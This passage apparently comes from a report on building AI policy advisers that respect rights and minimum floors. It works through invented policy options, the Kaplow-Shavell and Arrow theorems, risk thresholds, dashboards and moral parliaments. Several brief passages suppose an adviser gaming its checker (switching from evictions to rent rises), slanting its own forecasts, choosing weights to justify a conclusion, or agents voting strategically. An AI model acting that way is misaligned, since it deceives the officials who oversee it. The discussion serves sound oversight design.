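When several policies clear the floor, the total decides between them, and it counts a point for the worst-off the same as a point for anyone else. Officials might design a fifth policy that gives the 900 people at 8 an extra half point each, as A does, and lifts the other 100 from 3 to exactly 4. It scores 550 and beats B, although the worst-off residents end the year at 4 instead of the 7 they would reach under B.

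### Strict limits and penalties

Developers could subtract points for evictions instead of forbidding them. With a penalty of 100 points per person evicted, option C scores 840 − 1,000 = −160, so the adviser ranks it below doing nothing. But each neighbour who gains a point adds one to the score, while the deductions stay at 1,050 (the 1,000-point penalty plus the 50 points the ten residents lose). C's score turns positive once more than 1,050 neighbours gain a point.

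Any finite penalty can be outweighed if enough people gain, and a higher penalty only raises the number required. At a million points per person, the penalty for evicting ten people is 10 million points, but a policy that raised life satisfaction by 0.2 points across a country of 60 million would still outweigh it. At the Treasury's £13,000 per WELLBY, a 100-point penalty prices each resident's eviction at £1.3 million, but the residents receive none of that money.

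Subtracting a fixed penalty from the score for each eviction does have advantages over a strict limit. Ten evictions count ten times as much as one, so officials can still compare policies when every available one involves some evictions. A strict limit would forbid all of those policies and give officials no help in choosing among them.

Training normally requires a single number, and developers can express a strict limit in that form too. If a policy's total, *T*, is not negative, *T* ÷ (*T* + 1,000) rises with *T* but never reaches 1. Subtracting 1 from the score of every policy that breaches a right therefore puts those policies below zero and leaves the others at zero or above. Options A, B and D score 0.31, 0.29 and 0.41. C scores −0.54 and would stay below zero however many neighbours gained.

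### A breach that everyone prefers

Both penalties and strict limits can block a policy that would make everyone better off. *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2001) proves that this problem is hard to avoid. Under the Pareto principle, one option is better than another if everyone prefers it. A score violates this principle if it gives weight to something besides people's welfare and is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the amount of some ordinary good changes the score only slightly.

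The argument has four steps, which a penalty of just one point per eviction can illustrate.

1. If a score gives weight to something besides welfare, it must sometimes separate two states in which everyone is equally well off. In the first state, nobody loses a home. In the second, officials evict ten people but compensate them so well that all 1,000 residents are exactly as well off as in the first. The second state scores 10 points lower.
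2. Officials now give everyone in the second state a little extra money. All 1,000 people are better off than before, so they all prefer this third state to the first.
3. Because the score is continuous, a small enough payment raises it by less than 10 points. If the money is worth 0.005 points to each person, the score rises by 5.
4. The third state therefore scores 5 points lower than the first, although everyone prefers it.

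Larger penalties block larger improvements. In the version of option C where the ten evicted residents end the year at 8.1, everyone would be better off if the 100 people at 3 also gained 0.1 each. The gains would add up to 901 points, but with a penalty of 100 per eviction the policy would score −99. A strict limit would rule the policy out even if everyone gained far more. The theorem also applies to the single-number version of a strict limit, because handing out money doesn't change whether officials evicted anyone.

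Kaplow and Shavell conclude that anyone who accepts the Pareto principle must give up every non-welfarist standard, including the idea that a punishment should fit the crime. Blackorby and colleagues similarly think one option can be better than another only if it is better for at least one person. Otherwise, they worry, a government might recommend "empty gestures" that benefit nobody.

A limit can conflict with the Pareto principle, but less often than the example suggests. The theorem is about what people prefer, and a survey answer of 8.1 doesn't show that someone would rather have been evicted. If one of the ten would turn down the whole arrangement because officials never asked her, then not everyone prefers it, and the limit can block it without violating the Pareto principle.

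### Three replies to the theorem

In a comment published in the same journal, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) accept that the theorem holds within one society whose members have fixed preferences. But they object to the word "welfarism", because in their field it also means that every society must use the same formula for ranking welfare levels, whatever its history or customs.

Positive equity weights can be based on history rather than anyone's welfare and still never conflict with the Pareto principle, because the weighted sum always rises when everyone gains. Suppose an earlier government mistreated the group the ten residents belong to, so officials multiply the ten's gains and losses by 20. Option C then scores 890 − (20 × 50) = −110, while the version in which everyone gains scores 920 and passes.

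In a reply, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed with the comment but called it irrelevant to their purpose, because the standards they criticise rely on non-welfare facts within a single society. They are correct that weights are a poor substitute for a right, since officials who picked a different ten people would face no extra penalty.

Another reply is to give up continuity. In *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, Chang (2000) responded to an earlier version of the theorem by pointing out that a ranking can use fairness as a tiebreaker. Officials would compare totals first and consider evictions only when the totals were exactly equal. This ranking never rejects an option everyone prefers, but it protects hardly anyone. Option C would still rank above doing nothing because its total is 840 points higher.

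Chang's own proposal gives fairness much more weight. It entitles people to the fairest available option and lets officials replace it only with something that everyone prefers. Kaplow and Shavell objected that "the tiniest amount of administrative cost savings" could then outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang answers that this happens only when everyone prefers the savings, in which case they are waiving their rights.

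This reply seems the most useful for policy, because the right in the region's list already allows consent. If officials offer the ten £60,000 each and all of them accept, they breach nobody's right. Negotiation still takes time, and if all ten were certain to agree, everyone might be better off without the delay the limit causes. But officials usually can't know what people prefer without asking them.

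Much then depends on what people are entitled to at the start. If the fairest option is B, the 100 people at 3 can refuse to give it up for any version of C, however much officials pay the ten. If the starting point is the status quo, the 900 people at 8 could veto B whenever it made them worse off. Kaplow and Shavell gave an extreme example in which everyone except Bill, the richest person, is close to starvation, and Bill can block any change. Chang replies that no reasonable theory of fairness would give Bill that entitlement.

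Chang's proposal also makes the ranking of two options depend on whether a third is available, which violates the independence condition that the theorem for welfarism relies on. Kaplow and Shavell call such violations absurd, but the violations seem less absurd when people bargain over their rights, because what someone will accept depends on what would happen if she refused.

### The liberal paradox

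Amartya Sen had found a conflict between rights and the Pareto principle three decades earlier, without assuming continuity, in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). He starts from the idea that some choices belong to one person alone, such as whether she sleeps on her back or her belly. She should be free to have pink walls even if most of the community would prefer white. A welfare total doesn't guarantee that freedom, because it also counts how the neighbours feel about her walls.

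In a well-known example from Amartya Sen, two people called Prude and Lewd disagree about *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would rather Prude had to read it.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
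| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

If each man may decide what he reads, "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it", and "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so the Pareto principle ranks "Prude reads it" higher. The resulting ranking is circular, as Econlib, an economics website, explains. Each option is worse than another, so no score can represent the ranking.

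Officials can avoid the circle by treating the two rights as limits on what officials may do. They then leave both men alone, so Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't. Both would prefer that Prude read it instead of Lewd, and they could agree to swap. Under Chang's proposal, the swap would count as a waiver and rank first, although someone would have to check that Prude read the book.

Another option is to ignore people's preferences about what others read. Prude would then prefer not to read the book, Lewd would prefer to read it, and the conflict would disappear. This is sensible for books and bedroom walls, but it works less well for evictions, where the neighbours stand to benefit from the land and are not just being nosy.

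### Limits that conflict

Officials can respect every right against eviction, censorship and imprisonment at the same time by doing nothing, but they can't always fulfil every right that requires them to act. For example, a council that has promised the same flat to two families has to break at least one of those promises.

Floors also require results that are sometimes impossible to achieve. If option B were removed from the region's list, no remaining option, including doing nothing, would meet a floor of 4. No option would then satisfy the constrained rule, so officials would get no recommendation. The usual fix is to choose the option that comes closest to the floor and use the total only to break ties. Officials then need a way to measure closeness.

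Suppose the floor is 4, and 60 people are at 3.9 and 40 are at 1. The region can afford to lift either the 60 to 4 or the 40 to 3.5. Lifting the 60 leaves 40 people below the floor and a total shortfall of 120 points, while lifting the 40 leaves all 100 below the floor but a total shortfall of 26. Lifting the 60 is therefore better if officials count the people below the floor, but much worse if they add up how far everyone falls short. Counting people rewards an adviser for recommending help for those who need it least.

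Giving the floor strict priority can also use up the whole budget. Suppose illness keeps a resident's welfare score at 2, below the floor, and each extra £1 million raises it by 0.01 points. Officials who had to reduce the shortfall before doing anything else would spend their whole budget on her. Most people would want to stop at some point, which means weighing gains above the floor against losses below it.

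Rights and floors can also conflict with each other. For example, the only site for a clinic that would lift the 100 people from 3 to 7 might be the land where the ten residents live, and the ten might refuse every offer. Meeting the floor would then require evicting them, which the right forbids. If officials put the right first, the 100 people stay at 3. If they put the floor first, they evict ten people for a much better reason than in option C, but the right is no longer strict. A developer has to decide in advance which takes priority, or build the adviser to report the conflict and stop.

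### How likely does a breach have to be?

Unlike options A to D, real policies have uncertain effects. For example, one of the consent forms a housing scheme relies on may turn out to be forged. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers ways to apply an absolute prohibition in such cases and finds fault with each.

A limit that forbids any chance of a breach forbids almost everything, since no clerk can be completely sure that a form is genuine, but a limit that forbids only certain breaches almost never applies. Huemer's main example is the rule against knowingly punishing an innocent person. A court that required absolute certainty would never convict anyone, and if it convicted people when it was 99% sure, about 100 of every 10,000 people convicted would be innocent.

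Robert Nozick's theory of rights has the same difficulty, because he held that the right not to be put at risk is as strong as the right not to be harmed. According to a summary from Stockholm University, he discussed two ways out, banning risky acts or allowing them and compensating the victims, but neither is entirely satisfactory. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that avoiding paralysis would require a threshold between risks that violate a right and risks that don't.

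Jackson and Smith (2006) attacked thresholds in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* with a case about two skiers. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a bystander can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. He may shoot a murderer but not an innocent person, and he doesn't know whether either skier means to kill. Suppose he may shoot if the chance of innocence is below 5%, and that chance is 4% for each skier. Each shooting is permitted when judged separately, but the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 7.8%, so he may not shoot both.

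Under a 5% threshold, officials may approve two housing schemes that each have a 4% chance of an unlawful eviction, but not a single programme that combines them. An official who wanted the programme could get it approved by splitting it up. Small permitted risks also accumulate. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, calculates that a thousand separate risks of 1% make at least one breach about 99.996% likely.

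In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch defend thresholds by arguing that rights protect individuals, so there is no reason to add together the risks to different people. Officials would check, for each resident, whether the chance of wronging her was low enough. Splitting up a programme would then make no difference, because each resident's risk would stay the same.

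This fits the way people complain about being wronged, but it permits something close to option C. If each of the region's 1,000 residents has a 1% chance of an unlawful eviction, officials should expect to evict about ten people unlawfully, as many as under C. The only difference is that nobody knows in advance which ten. Tarsney finds it hard to believe that officials may act when they don't know the victims' names but not when they do.

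Tarsney still thinks a threshold can be justified, and derives one from a principle of rational choice. Someone, for example, has a ticket to a match but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. If keeping a promise matters more than any pleasure, and breaking one is worse than any disappointment, then painting is at least as likely as going to the match to reach any given level of value, provided the chance that they made the promise is at least one half. Below one half, the comparison doesn't settle the choice. Taken alone, this threshold would allow a housing scheme with a 49% chance of a breach, but Tarsney presents it as the minimum caution a rational person must take, and other principles could demand more.

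In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, the philosopher Martin Smith tries to keep absolute priority under risk by ignoring abnormal outcomes instead of improbable ones. A forged form that gets past careful checks is abnormal because it would need a special explanation. A wrong entry in a register with a known 1% error rate would not, so officials could not ignore it. This gives them a good reason to clean up the register. But across a thousand schemes, some forgeries will probably get through, even though officials would have ignored that possibility when assessing each scheme.

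Penalties avoid these puzzles. At 100 points per person, a 1% chance of evicting ten people lowers the score by 10 points, and a hundred such risks lower it by 1,000, the same as one certain breach. Splitting or combining schemes doesn't change the total penalty. An adviser trained on average scores would tend to treat even a strict limit this way, so a large enough gain could outweigh a small risk of a breach, even under a rule that no gain can outweigh a breach. Suppose a new policy would gain 1,000 WELLBYs and has a 5% chance of a breach. In the single-number version of a strict limit, its average score is 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45, higher than option D's 0.41.

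Developers who want a stricter limit can apply it to what officials do, requiring them to check every title deed, visit every household, and return any home they take by mistake. Officials can follow these instructions fully even when they can't guarantee the result.

### Limits that give way in an emergency

Many people who believe in rights think that rights can be overridden when enough is at stake. This view is called threshold deontology. Deontology holds that some acts are wrong even when they would lead to better results, and the threshold is the point at which the results become important enough to justify such an act. In experiments about harming some people to save others, many people's answers seem to fit this view.

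A threshold and a penalty give different rankings, although they sound similar. Suppose officials may evict people only if the net gain exceeds 100 points for each person evicted, so that evicting ten people requires a net gain of more than 1,000 points.

| Neighbours who gain a point | Net gain | Score with a penalty | Result with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 890 | 840 | −160 | Forbidden |
| 1,050 | 1,000 | 0 | Forbidden |
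| 1,051 | 1,001 | 1 | Allowed, and ranks first |

With 1,051 neighbours, the penalty leaves option C with a score of 1, far below the other three options. Under the threshold rule, the prohibition lapses completely and the full gain of 1,001 counts, so one extra neighbour moves C from forbidden to first place. An adviser that supplied its own forecasts would have a strong incentive to predict that extra neighbour.

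Thresholds also give officials a reason to combine projects. Suppose one project evicts ten people for a net gain of 1,500 and passes, while another evicts ten for a gain of 600 and fails. Together they evict 20 people for a gain of 2,100, which is above the combined threshold of 2,000. The second group then loses its homes because the first project's surplus covers the second's shortfall.

A defender can answer that small benefits don't count toward the threshold, however many people receive them. Perhaps officials may evict ten families to build a flood barrier that will save a hundred lives, but not to give any number of neighbours one more point each. This is probably closer to what most people believe, and it would rule out option C at any scale. But it requires deciding which benefits are serious enough to count, which raises the difficulties with limited aggregation again.

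No calculation shows where the threshold should be, so 100 points per person is an arbitrary choice, and so is 1,000. This is a limited problem, because speed limits and the age of majority are somewhat arbitrary too, and people still need them. But drivers don't set their own speed limits, and a right protects nobody if the government can choose the threshold after it has seen the project.

### Constrained pluralism

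In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) proposes judging AI's effects on society by people's lasting ability to live well, which Ruan argues should count as economic value if AI can do most intellectual work. This ability includes people's physical, emotional, financial, relational and spiritual wellbeing and the state of the planet. Ruan's rule for trade-offs, "constrained pluralism", lets evaluators add up gains and losses above agreed floors. Below the floors, gains can't automatically make up for losses. For example, more convenient entertainment should not offset the destruction of a community's basic health.

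Ruan argues that AI makes such limits more important because a system whose objective is slightly wrong can pursue it on a very large scale.

The proposal avoids the main fault of a plain sum, but it can't yet rank the region's four policies. Ruan describes the framework in words and leaves the formal version and its calibration for later, so that the mathematics doesn't hide the value judgements. That order is reasonable, but someone still has to choose the floors. In the region, a floor of 3 leads to policy D or even C, depending on which rights are on the list, while a floor of 4 leads to B.

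Anyone who turned the framework into a scoring rule would also have to decide what to do when two floors conflict or there isn't enough money to lift everyone above them, and how likely a breach must be before it counts. Ruan says these decisions should be made legitimate through open procedures, participation by the people affected, and independent checks. But a fair procedure could still produce many different floors.

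### Who decides whether a policy breaches a right?

An analyst can use a survey to check whether a minimum standard has been met, but not whether officials have breached a right. If the council raises the ten residents' rent by 80% and they leave, someone has to judge whether that counts as eviction. If it first closes their road and cuts off their bus service, someone has to judge whether their agreement to move is still consent. In India in 1976, many men agreed to sterilisation because officials would otherwise have refused them ration cards or licences, but a count of consent forms would have shown no breach of their rights.

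Someone has to interpret the right and apply it to the case. In a country with working courts, a judge ultimately does this after hearing from both sides, and gives reasons that a higher court can review. Officials also need an earlier check, because a ruling made after demolition starts is of limited use to the ten residents. A tribunal or a legal team independent of the department that wants the project could carry out this check before officials compare any totals.

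Developers might train a second AI to do the checking, because an adviser in training produces far more proposals than lawyers could read. People would still have to label the checker's training examples, and even a small error rate could let the adviser recommend a breach. Suppose the adviser considers 1,000 proposals, of which 100 breach a right, and the checker catches 98 of those. If proposals that breach rights tend to have the highest totals, as option C does, one of the two it missed may well rank first among the proposals that remain, and the adviser would recommend it.

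Training makes this worse, because the adviser scores higher whenever it finds a kind of breach the checker misses. For example, it might switch from proposing evictions to proposing rent rises. People therefore need to review the adviser's top recommendations as well as a random sample, and add the missed cases to the checker's training data.

Ideally, whoever makes the judgement would not see the total, because an official who knows that 840 points depend on her answer will find it easier to call the eviction a relocation.

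## Should advice carry several scores instead of one?

Instead of a single total, an adviser could report a separate score for each thing officials care about and leave the choice to them. For the invented region, the scores look like this:

| Option | Total life satisfaction | Average | Lowest level | People evicted without consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 7,500 | 7.50 | 3 | 0 |
| A | 7,950 | 7.95 | 3 | 0 |
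| B | 7,900 | 7.90 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 8,340 | 8.34 | 3 | 10 |
| D | 8,200 | 7.19 | 3 | 0 |

Officials can drop an option if another is at least as good in every column and better in at least one. That rules out doing nothing, because option A has a higher total and average and ties with it in the other columns. All four policies remain, because C has the highest total and average, B helps the worst-off most, D has a larger total than A or B without evicting anybody, and A has a better average than B or D.

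A better alternative can shorten the list. If one raised the 900 people at 8 to 8.5 and the other 100 from 3 to 4, the total would be 8,050 and nobody would be below 4, so officials could drop A.

The choice of columns also affects which options remain. Removing the evictions column leaves only B and C, because C is then at least as good as A and D in every column. Removing the total instead rules out D, because doing nothing gives a higher average and is otherwise just as good.

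In the 1930s and 1940s, some economists ranked one policy above another only if it was a Pareto improvement, meaning that it made someone better off and no one worse off. They did this to avoid weighing one person's gain against another's loss. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, recounts that this severely limited what they could say about actual policy choices. Most policies have losers. Advice with several scores has a similar problem if one option can rank above another only when it is at least as good on every score, because most options are worse than some rival on at least one.

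### Dashboards

A dashboard presents the separate scores without an overall ranking. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, take a similar approach to 11 policies for managing economic disruption from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The two economists, who work at Google DeepMind, consider the policies under four headings:

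- agency and democratic empowerment
- welfare and resilience
- durability across scenarios
- feasibility and implementation

Scoring agency separately from welfare helps when officials hold a sham consultation that leaves residents satisfied, because the welfare score may rise but the agency score should not. If someone then combines the scores, however, a large enough gain in welfare can offset the loss of agency.

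A DeepMind research paper, also titled *Economic Policy for AGI*, covers 24 policies on work, welfare and tax. It uses several AI agents for automated evaluation and considers futures ranging from mild disruption to an economy with no human labour. It recommends a phased, "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, under which the tax authority pays people below a set income instead of taxing them.

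In decision theory, a policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy for the future that occurs. Suppose a wage subsidy is worth 10 to the public if few jobs disappear but only 2 if most do, while a guaranteed income is worth 7 in the first case and 9 in the second. The subsidy's largest possible regret is 7 (9 − 2) and the guaranteed income's is 3 (10 − 7), so a cautious government would choose the guaranteed income. Comparing regrets is a sensible way to handle uncertainty about the future, but it doesn't help people who disagree about values, because someone has already put each policy's effects on one scale.

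Using several agents to fill in a dashboard doesn't guarantee independent opinions either. Keshmirian and colleagues found that models accepted more direct harm after debating copies of themselves. They collected the final ratings in private and told each model to assume that the others would not see its answer, so the shift is hard to explain as politeness towards the group. Evaluators who want independent scores should collect them before the agents talk to each other.

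### Weighting the columns

Officials who want a ranking can use multi-criteria analysis. They convert each column to a common scale, give it a weight and add up each option's weighted scores. A simple conversion gives the best option in each column 1 and the worst 0, and scores the others in proportion between them.

| Option | Total | Average | Lowest level | Consent | Score with equal weights |
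|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0 | 1 | 0.44 |
| B | 0 | 0.62 | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.68 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.42 |

Option B scores highest with equal weights. If officials shift weight equally from the last two columns to the first two, option C overtakes B once the total and the average together have more than about 59% of the weight.

Officials can get the same result without changing the weights by counting something twice. For example, they could add a column for each policy's monetary value, at £13,000 per WELLBY. This column only restates the total in pounds, but with five equal weights C scores 0.60 and B scores 0.52. The original table already double counts to some extent, since the total and the average give the same information about options A, B and C.

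The scale causes a different problem, because adding an option nobody wants can change the order of the others. If officials put "do nothing" back on the list, the lowest total drops from 7,900 to 7,500. Option A's converted total then rises from 0.11 to 0.54, and its overall score rises to 0.55, which puts it ahead of C. The conversion also doesn't reflect how serious the worst result is. C would still get 0 for consent if it evicted one person instead of ten.

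### A simulation with adjustable weights

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) uses multi-criteria analysis to look for policies against three harms from generative AI: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalist media.

1. Members of the public read short stories set in the United States about five years ahead, in which one of the harms occurs. They suggested remedies, such as teaching digital literacy in schools, and rated how strongly they agreed with each one and how high a priority it was.
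2. The researchers rated the cost of each remedy from 1 to 3, or marked it as legally or technically unworkable.
3. A language model rewrote the stories as if a set of remedies were in force. OpenAI's o3-mini then rated how severe and widespread the harm was in the old and new versions.
4. The researchers scored each set as α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public rating, where α, β and γ are the weights.

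The 31 remedies for political manipulation can be combined in more than two billion ways. The researchers searched these combinations with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best sets found so far and makes small random changes to them.

The results below are averages across the three harms. The last column shows how far o3-mini's severity rating fell on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Weight on harm reduction | Weight on cost | Weight on public rating | Remedies chosen | Fall in severity |
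|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.28 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 3 | 1.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 1.76 |

Depending on the weights, the recommended policy ranges from a single remedy to 11. The shortest lists are short partly because the formula adds up the costs of the remedies in a set but averages their public ratings. Adding a second remedy that is just as popular as the first therefore raises the cost and leaves the public rating unchanged. Barnett and colleagues chose the average so that the formula wouldn't reward selecting everything. The choice is reasonable, but it affects the recommendation and isn't one of the three weights.

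The fall in severity also comes from ratings of stories in which a model imagined what a remedy would do. The researchers say that they measure perceived harm reduction and that officials would still have to test whether a policy works. o3-mini's severity ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with people's average ratings, but people often disagreed with one another. In a broader set of stories, agreement between raters averaged 0.07, where 1 means perfect agreement.

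### The same advice under several formulas

An official could also ask the adviser for its best policy under several social welfare functions. Among options A, B and C, which leave the region's population unchanged, C comes first under the total, the average and the sum of square roots. B comes first under the −1/*U* formula and Rawls's rule, which both give more priority to the worst-off. From these five results, the official can see that the choice between B and C depends on how much priority the worst-off should get, rather than on the forecasts.

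The economist Paul Samuelson thought economists could legitimately work out the consequences of value judgements they don't share. Manski makes a similar case for using a formula to state what people mean by a vague word such as "equity". Doing so may not end their disagreement, but it should clear up some misunderstandings.

The software company Salesforce built an AI Economist that learned tax policies in a simulated economy for two different objectives. One combined equality with productivity, and the other added up everyone's utility. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, in which simulated workers gathered wood and stone, built houses and paid tax, while the AI set the tax brackets to maximise equality multiplied by productivity. It set marginal rates above 50% at every income level, and up to 80% for people on lower incomes.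 Tacchetti and colleagues doubt that any government could adopt such a plan. They attribute part of the problem to simulated workers responding to taxes differently from people, so changing the objective would not necessarily fix it.

Repeating the advice under all five of the region's formulas has a more basic limit, because the formulas use only people's welfare levels. None of them counts the evictions against a policy except through their effect on welfare.

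### A moral parliament

A moral parliament can include theories that do object. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed it for people unsure which ethical theory is right. Each theory gets imaginary delegates in proportion to how credible it seems, and the delegates debate, bargain and vote.

Suppose officials divide the seats among three theories and consider only A, B and C:

| Theory | Seats | Best | Middle | Worst |
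|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 40% | C | A | B |
| Priority for the worse off (the −1/*U* formula) | 35% | B | C | A |
| No forced evictions, otherwise total welfare | 25% | A | B | C |

If each delegate votes for one option, C wins with 40%, although delegates with 60% of the seats prefer B to C. Bargaining might prevent this. Over a long series of decisions, the rights delegates could trade their votes on bus routes and clinics for support against evictions. Delegates for the theory with the most at stake in a decision could then win that decision, even with few seats.

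Bostrom added a rule to stop delegates for a theory with 51% of the seats from ignoring the other delegates. Delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes actually wins. A majority that fears losing the lottery has a reason to compromise.

The parliament gives officials no method for assigning seats to each theory. No experiment can show that total welfare deserves 40% of the seats, and a developer who gave it 55% could still describe the result as a compromise between theories. An AI adviser that played all the delegates would also decide how hard each of them bargained.

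### Arrow's theorem

Pairwise votes in this parliament form a cycle, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the policy. A beats B by 65% to 35%, B beats C by 60% to 40%, and C beats A by 75% to 25%. If the delegates vote on A against B first and then put the winner against C, C wins. If they start with B against C, A wins, and if they start with A against C, B wins.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can entirely avoid this kind of trouble. He looked for a method that could take any set of rankings of three or more options and combine them into one ranking without circles. He added three conditions:

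- If every voter ranks one option above another, the combined ranking does too.
- The combined ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No voter is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail whatever the others think.

No method meets all these requirements, whether the voters are people, ethical theories or scores on a dashboard. Giving some voters more seats than others doesn't help, because Arrow's theorem doesn't require equal votes.

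A points system avoids a circle but breaks Arrow's second condition. Suppose each delegate gives 2 points to her best option, 1 to the next and 0 to the worst. With 100 delegates, C gets 115 points, B gets 95 and A gets 90. If officials then withdraw A, which came last, B beats C by 60 votes to 40. The ranking of B and C therefore depends on whether A is available.

Points also reward dishonest voting. If the 25 rights delegates pretend that B is their favourite and put A second, B gets 120 points and beats C, which they like least. Tacchetti and colleagues note that ranked voting makes strategic behaviour inevitable unless people accept other drawbacks, such as a dictator or a restricted set of options. Delegates who exist only in a calculation may vote honestly, but departments that send their own AI agents to negotiate can't count on the agents to do so.

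### Putting theories on one scale

Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use rankings alone. A ranking shows that the rights theory puts B above C but not by how much. If officials also know the size of each gap, they can add up the theories' scores and get a ranking without circles.

The scores must first be converted to comparable units, since one theory's are in WELLBYs and another's are counts of violations. One method, normalisation, gives each theory's best option 1 and its worst 0. The rights theory's scores below are invented, with B slightly lower than A.

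| Theory | Seats | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 40% | 0.11 | 0 | 1 |
| Priority for the worse off | 35% | 0 | 1 | 0.29 |
| No forced evictions | 25% | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

B wins, but the result depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose someone proposes option E, which raises the 900 people at 8 to 8.7 and lowers the 100 people at 3 to 1. E does so badly on the priority theory that it stretches the theory's scale, leaving A, B and C close together at 0.84, 1 and 0.89. The new weighted sums are 0.59 for A, 0.58 for B, 0.71 for C and 0.27 for E. Adding E therefore changes the winner from B to C, the evictions, even though E itself comes last.

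Officials can prevent this by fixing the scale before they draw up the list. Barnett and colleagues generated 1,000 random sets of remedies for each harm and used the spread of the sets' scores on each criterion as the unit for that criterion. Adding a new proposal then doesn't change the scores of the others. But the weights still depend on which sets the researchers generated. If most of the random sets had cost about the same, a small saving would have counted as a large advantage.

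Normalising also assumes that the best and worst options are equally far apart for every theory. If the region had to choose only between A and B, the difference of 50 WELLBYs, or 0.05 points per resident, would become a full step from 0 to 1 on the total-welfare theory's scale. In a choice between A and C, ten evictions would be the same full step on the rights theory's scale. A theory with little at stake therefore gets as much influence as one with a great deal at stake. And if a theory treats rights as strict limits, giving a violation any finite score turns the limit into a penalty.

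### Training on votes

Developers could avoid choosing a theory by training an AI on what people vote for. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tried this with a four-player game in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). In each round, one player got 10 coins and the other three got a smaller, equal amount, though in some games all four got 10. Players then decided how many of their coins to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a set of rules determined how to share it out.

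The researchers compared the AI's rules with three standard ones. Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while three poor players have 2 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rule | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
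| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the share of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate human players. They then trained another network to choose the payouts that would win the most votes from these simulated players. New groups of people then played under both the AI's rules and a rival set, and voted for the rules they wanted to play under again.

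The AI's rules won 66% of votes against a strict egalitarian rule, 61% against a libertarian rule and 54.5% against a liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal games, where the poor players had 2 coins each, the AI's rules did no better than the liberal egalitarian rule. The AI's rules were broadly liberal egalitarian but returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. They also won 62% of votes against human referees, whom the researchers had trained for about an hour and paid for each vote the referees won.

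Another experiment shows why the AI needed realistic voters. When the researchers trained it on simulated players who sought only to maximise their own returns, it learned to pay mainly the three poor players, who were a majority. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and everyone did worse. When asked to choose between the two AI systems, 57% of people preferred the one trained on imitations of human players.

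In this game the rich player could protect herself by withholding her coins, but the ten residents in option C have nothing to withhold. If everyone in the region votes for whichever option leaves them better off, C beats option B by 890 votes to 110 and doing nothing by 890 to 10, so an adviser trained to win votes would recommend C.

Voting can protect a minority less well than a total does. If the 890 neighbours each gained only 0.01 points from the evictions, total welfare would fall by 41 points, and an adviser graded on the total would reject the policy. The vote would still be 890 to 10, because each person has one vote regardless of how much they gain or lose.

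Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest adding protections for minorities to the AI's objective, much as the law protects them now. They think the problem is less severe in their game because the disadvantaged players outnumber the advantaged one. They also reject "AI government" and want elected people to remain in charge of implementing policies. Tacchetti and colleagues add that training on votes captures only a limited version of democracy, without deliberation, institutions or representative leaders.

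Popularity can still be one of several scores. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports a survey on 79 economic policies, from wage insurance to a national wealth fund. CSAIP, which combines polling with policy design, says it doesn't simply endorse the most popular policies, because they may not be the best ones.

The simulation of AI harms shows why a separate check is useful. Members of the public were asked whether the government should take legal action against news organisations that spread fake news, and their average agreement was 5.8 out of 7. The researchers marked this remedy as unworkable because it would restrict freedom of speech and the press. They recommend excluding such remedies from the start rather than treating the problem as a large drawback to be weighed. One researcher's objection was enough to rule a remedy out, which makes the check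 a strong safeguard, but the public had no say in who held that veto.

### Who chooses the weights, and when?

An adviser that picks its own weights can reach almost any conclusion while appearing neutral. To recommend option C, it could give the total and the average a combined 60% of the weight and call the result balanced. Manski similarly worries that some economists may choose a social welfare function because it justifies a policy they already favour.

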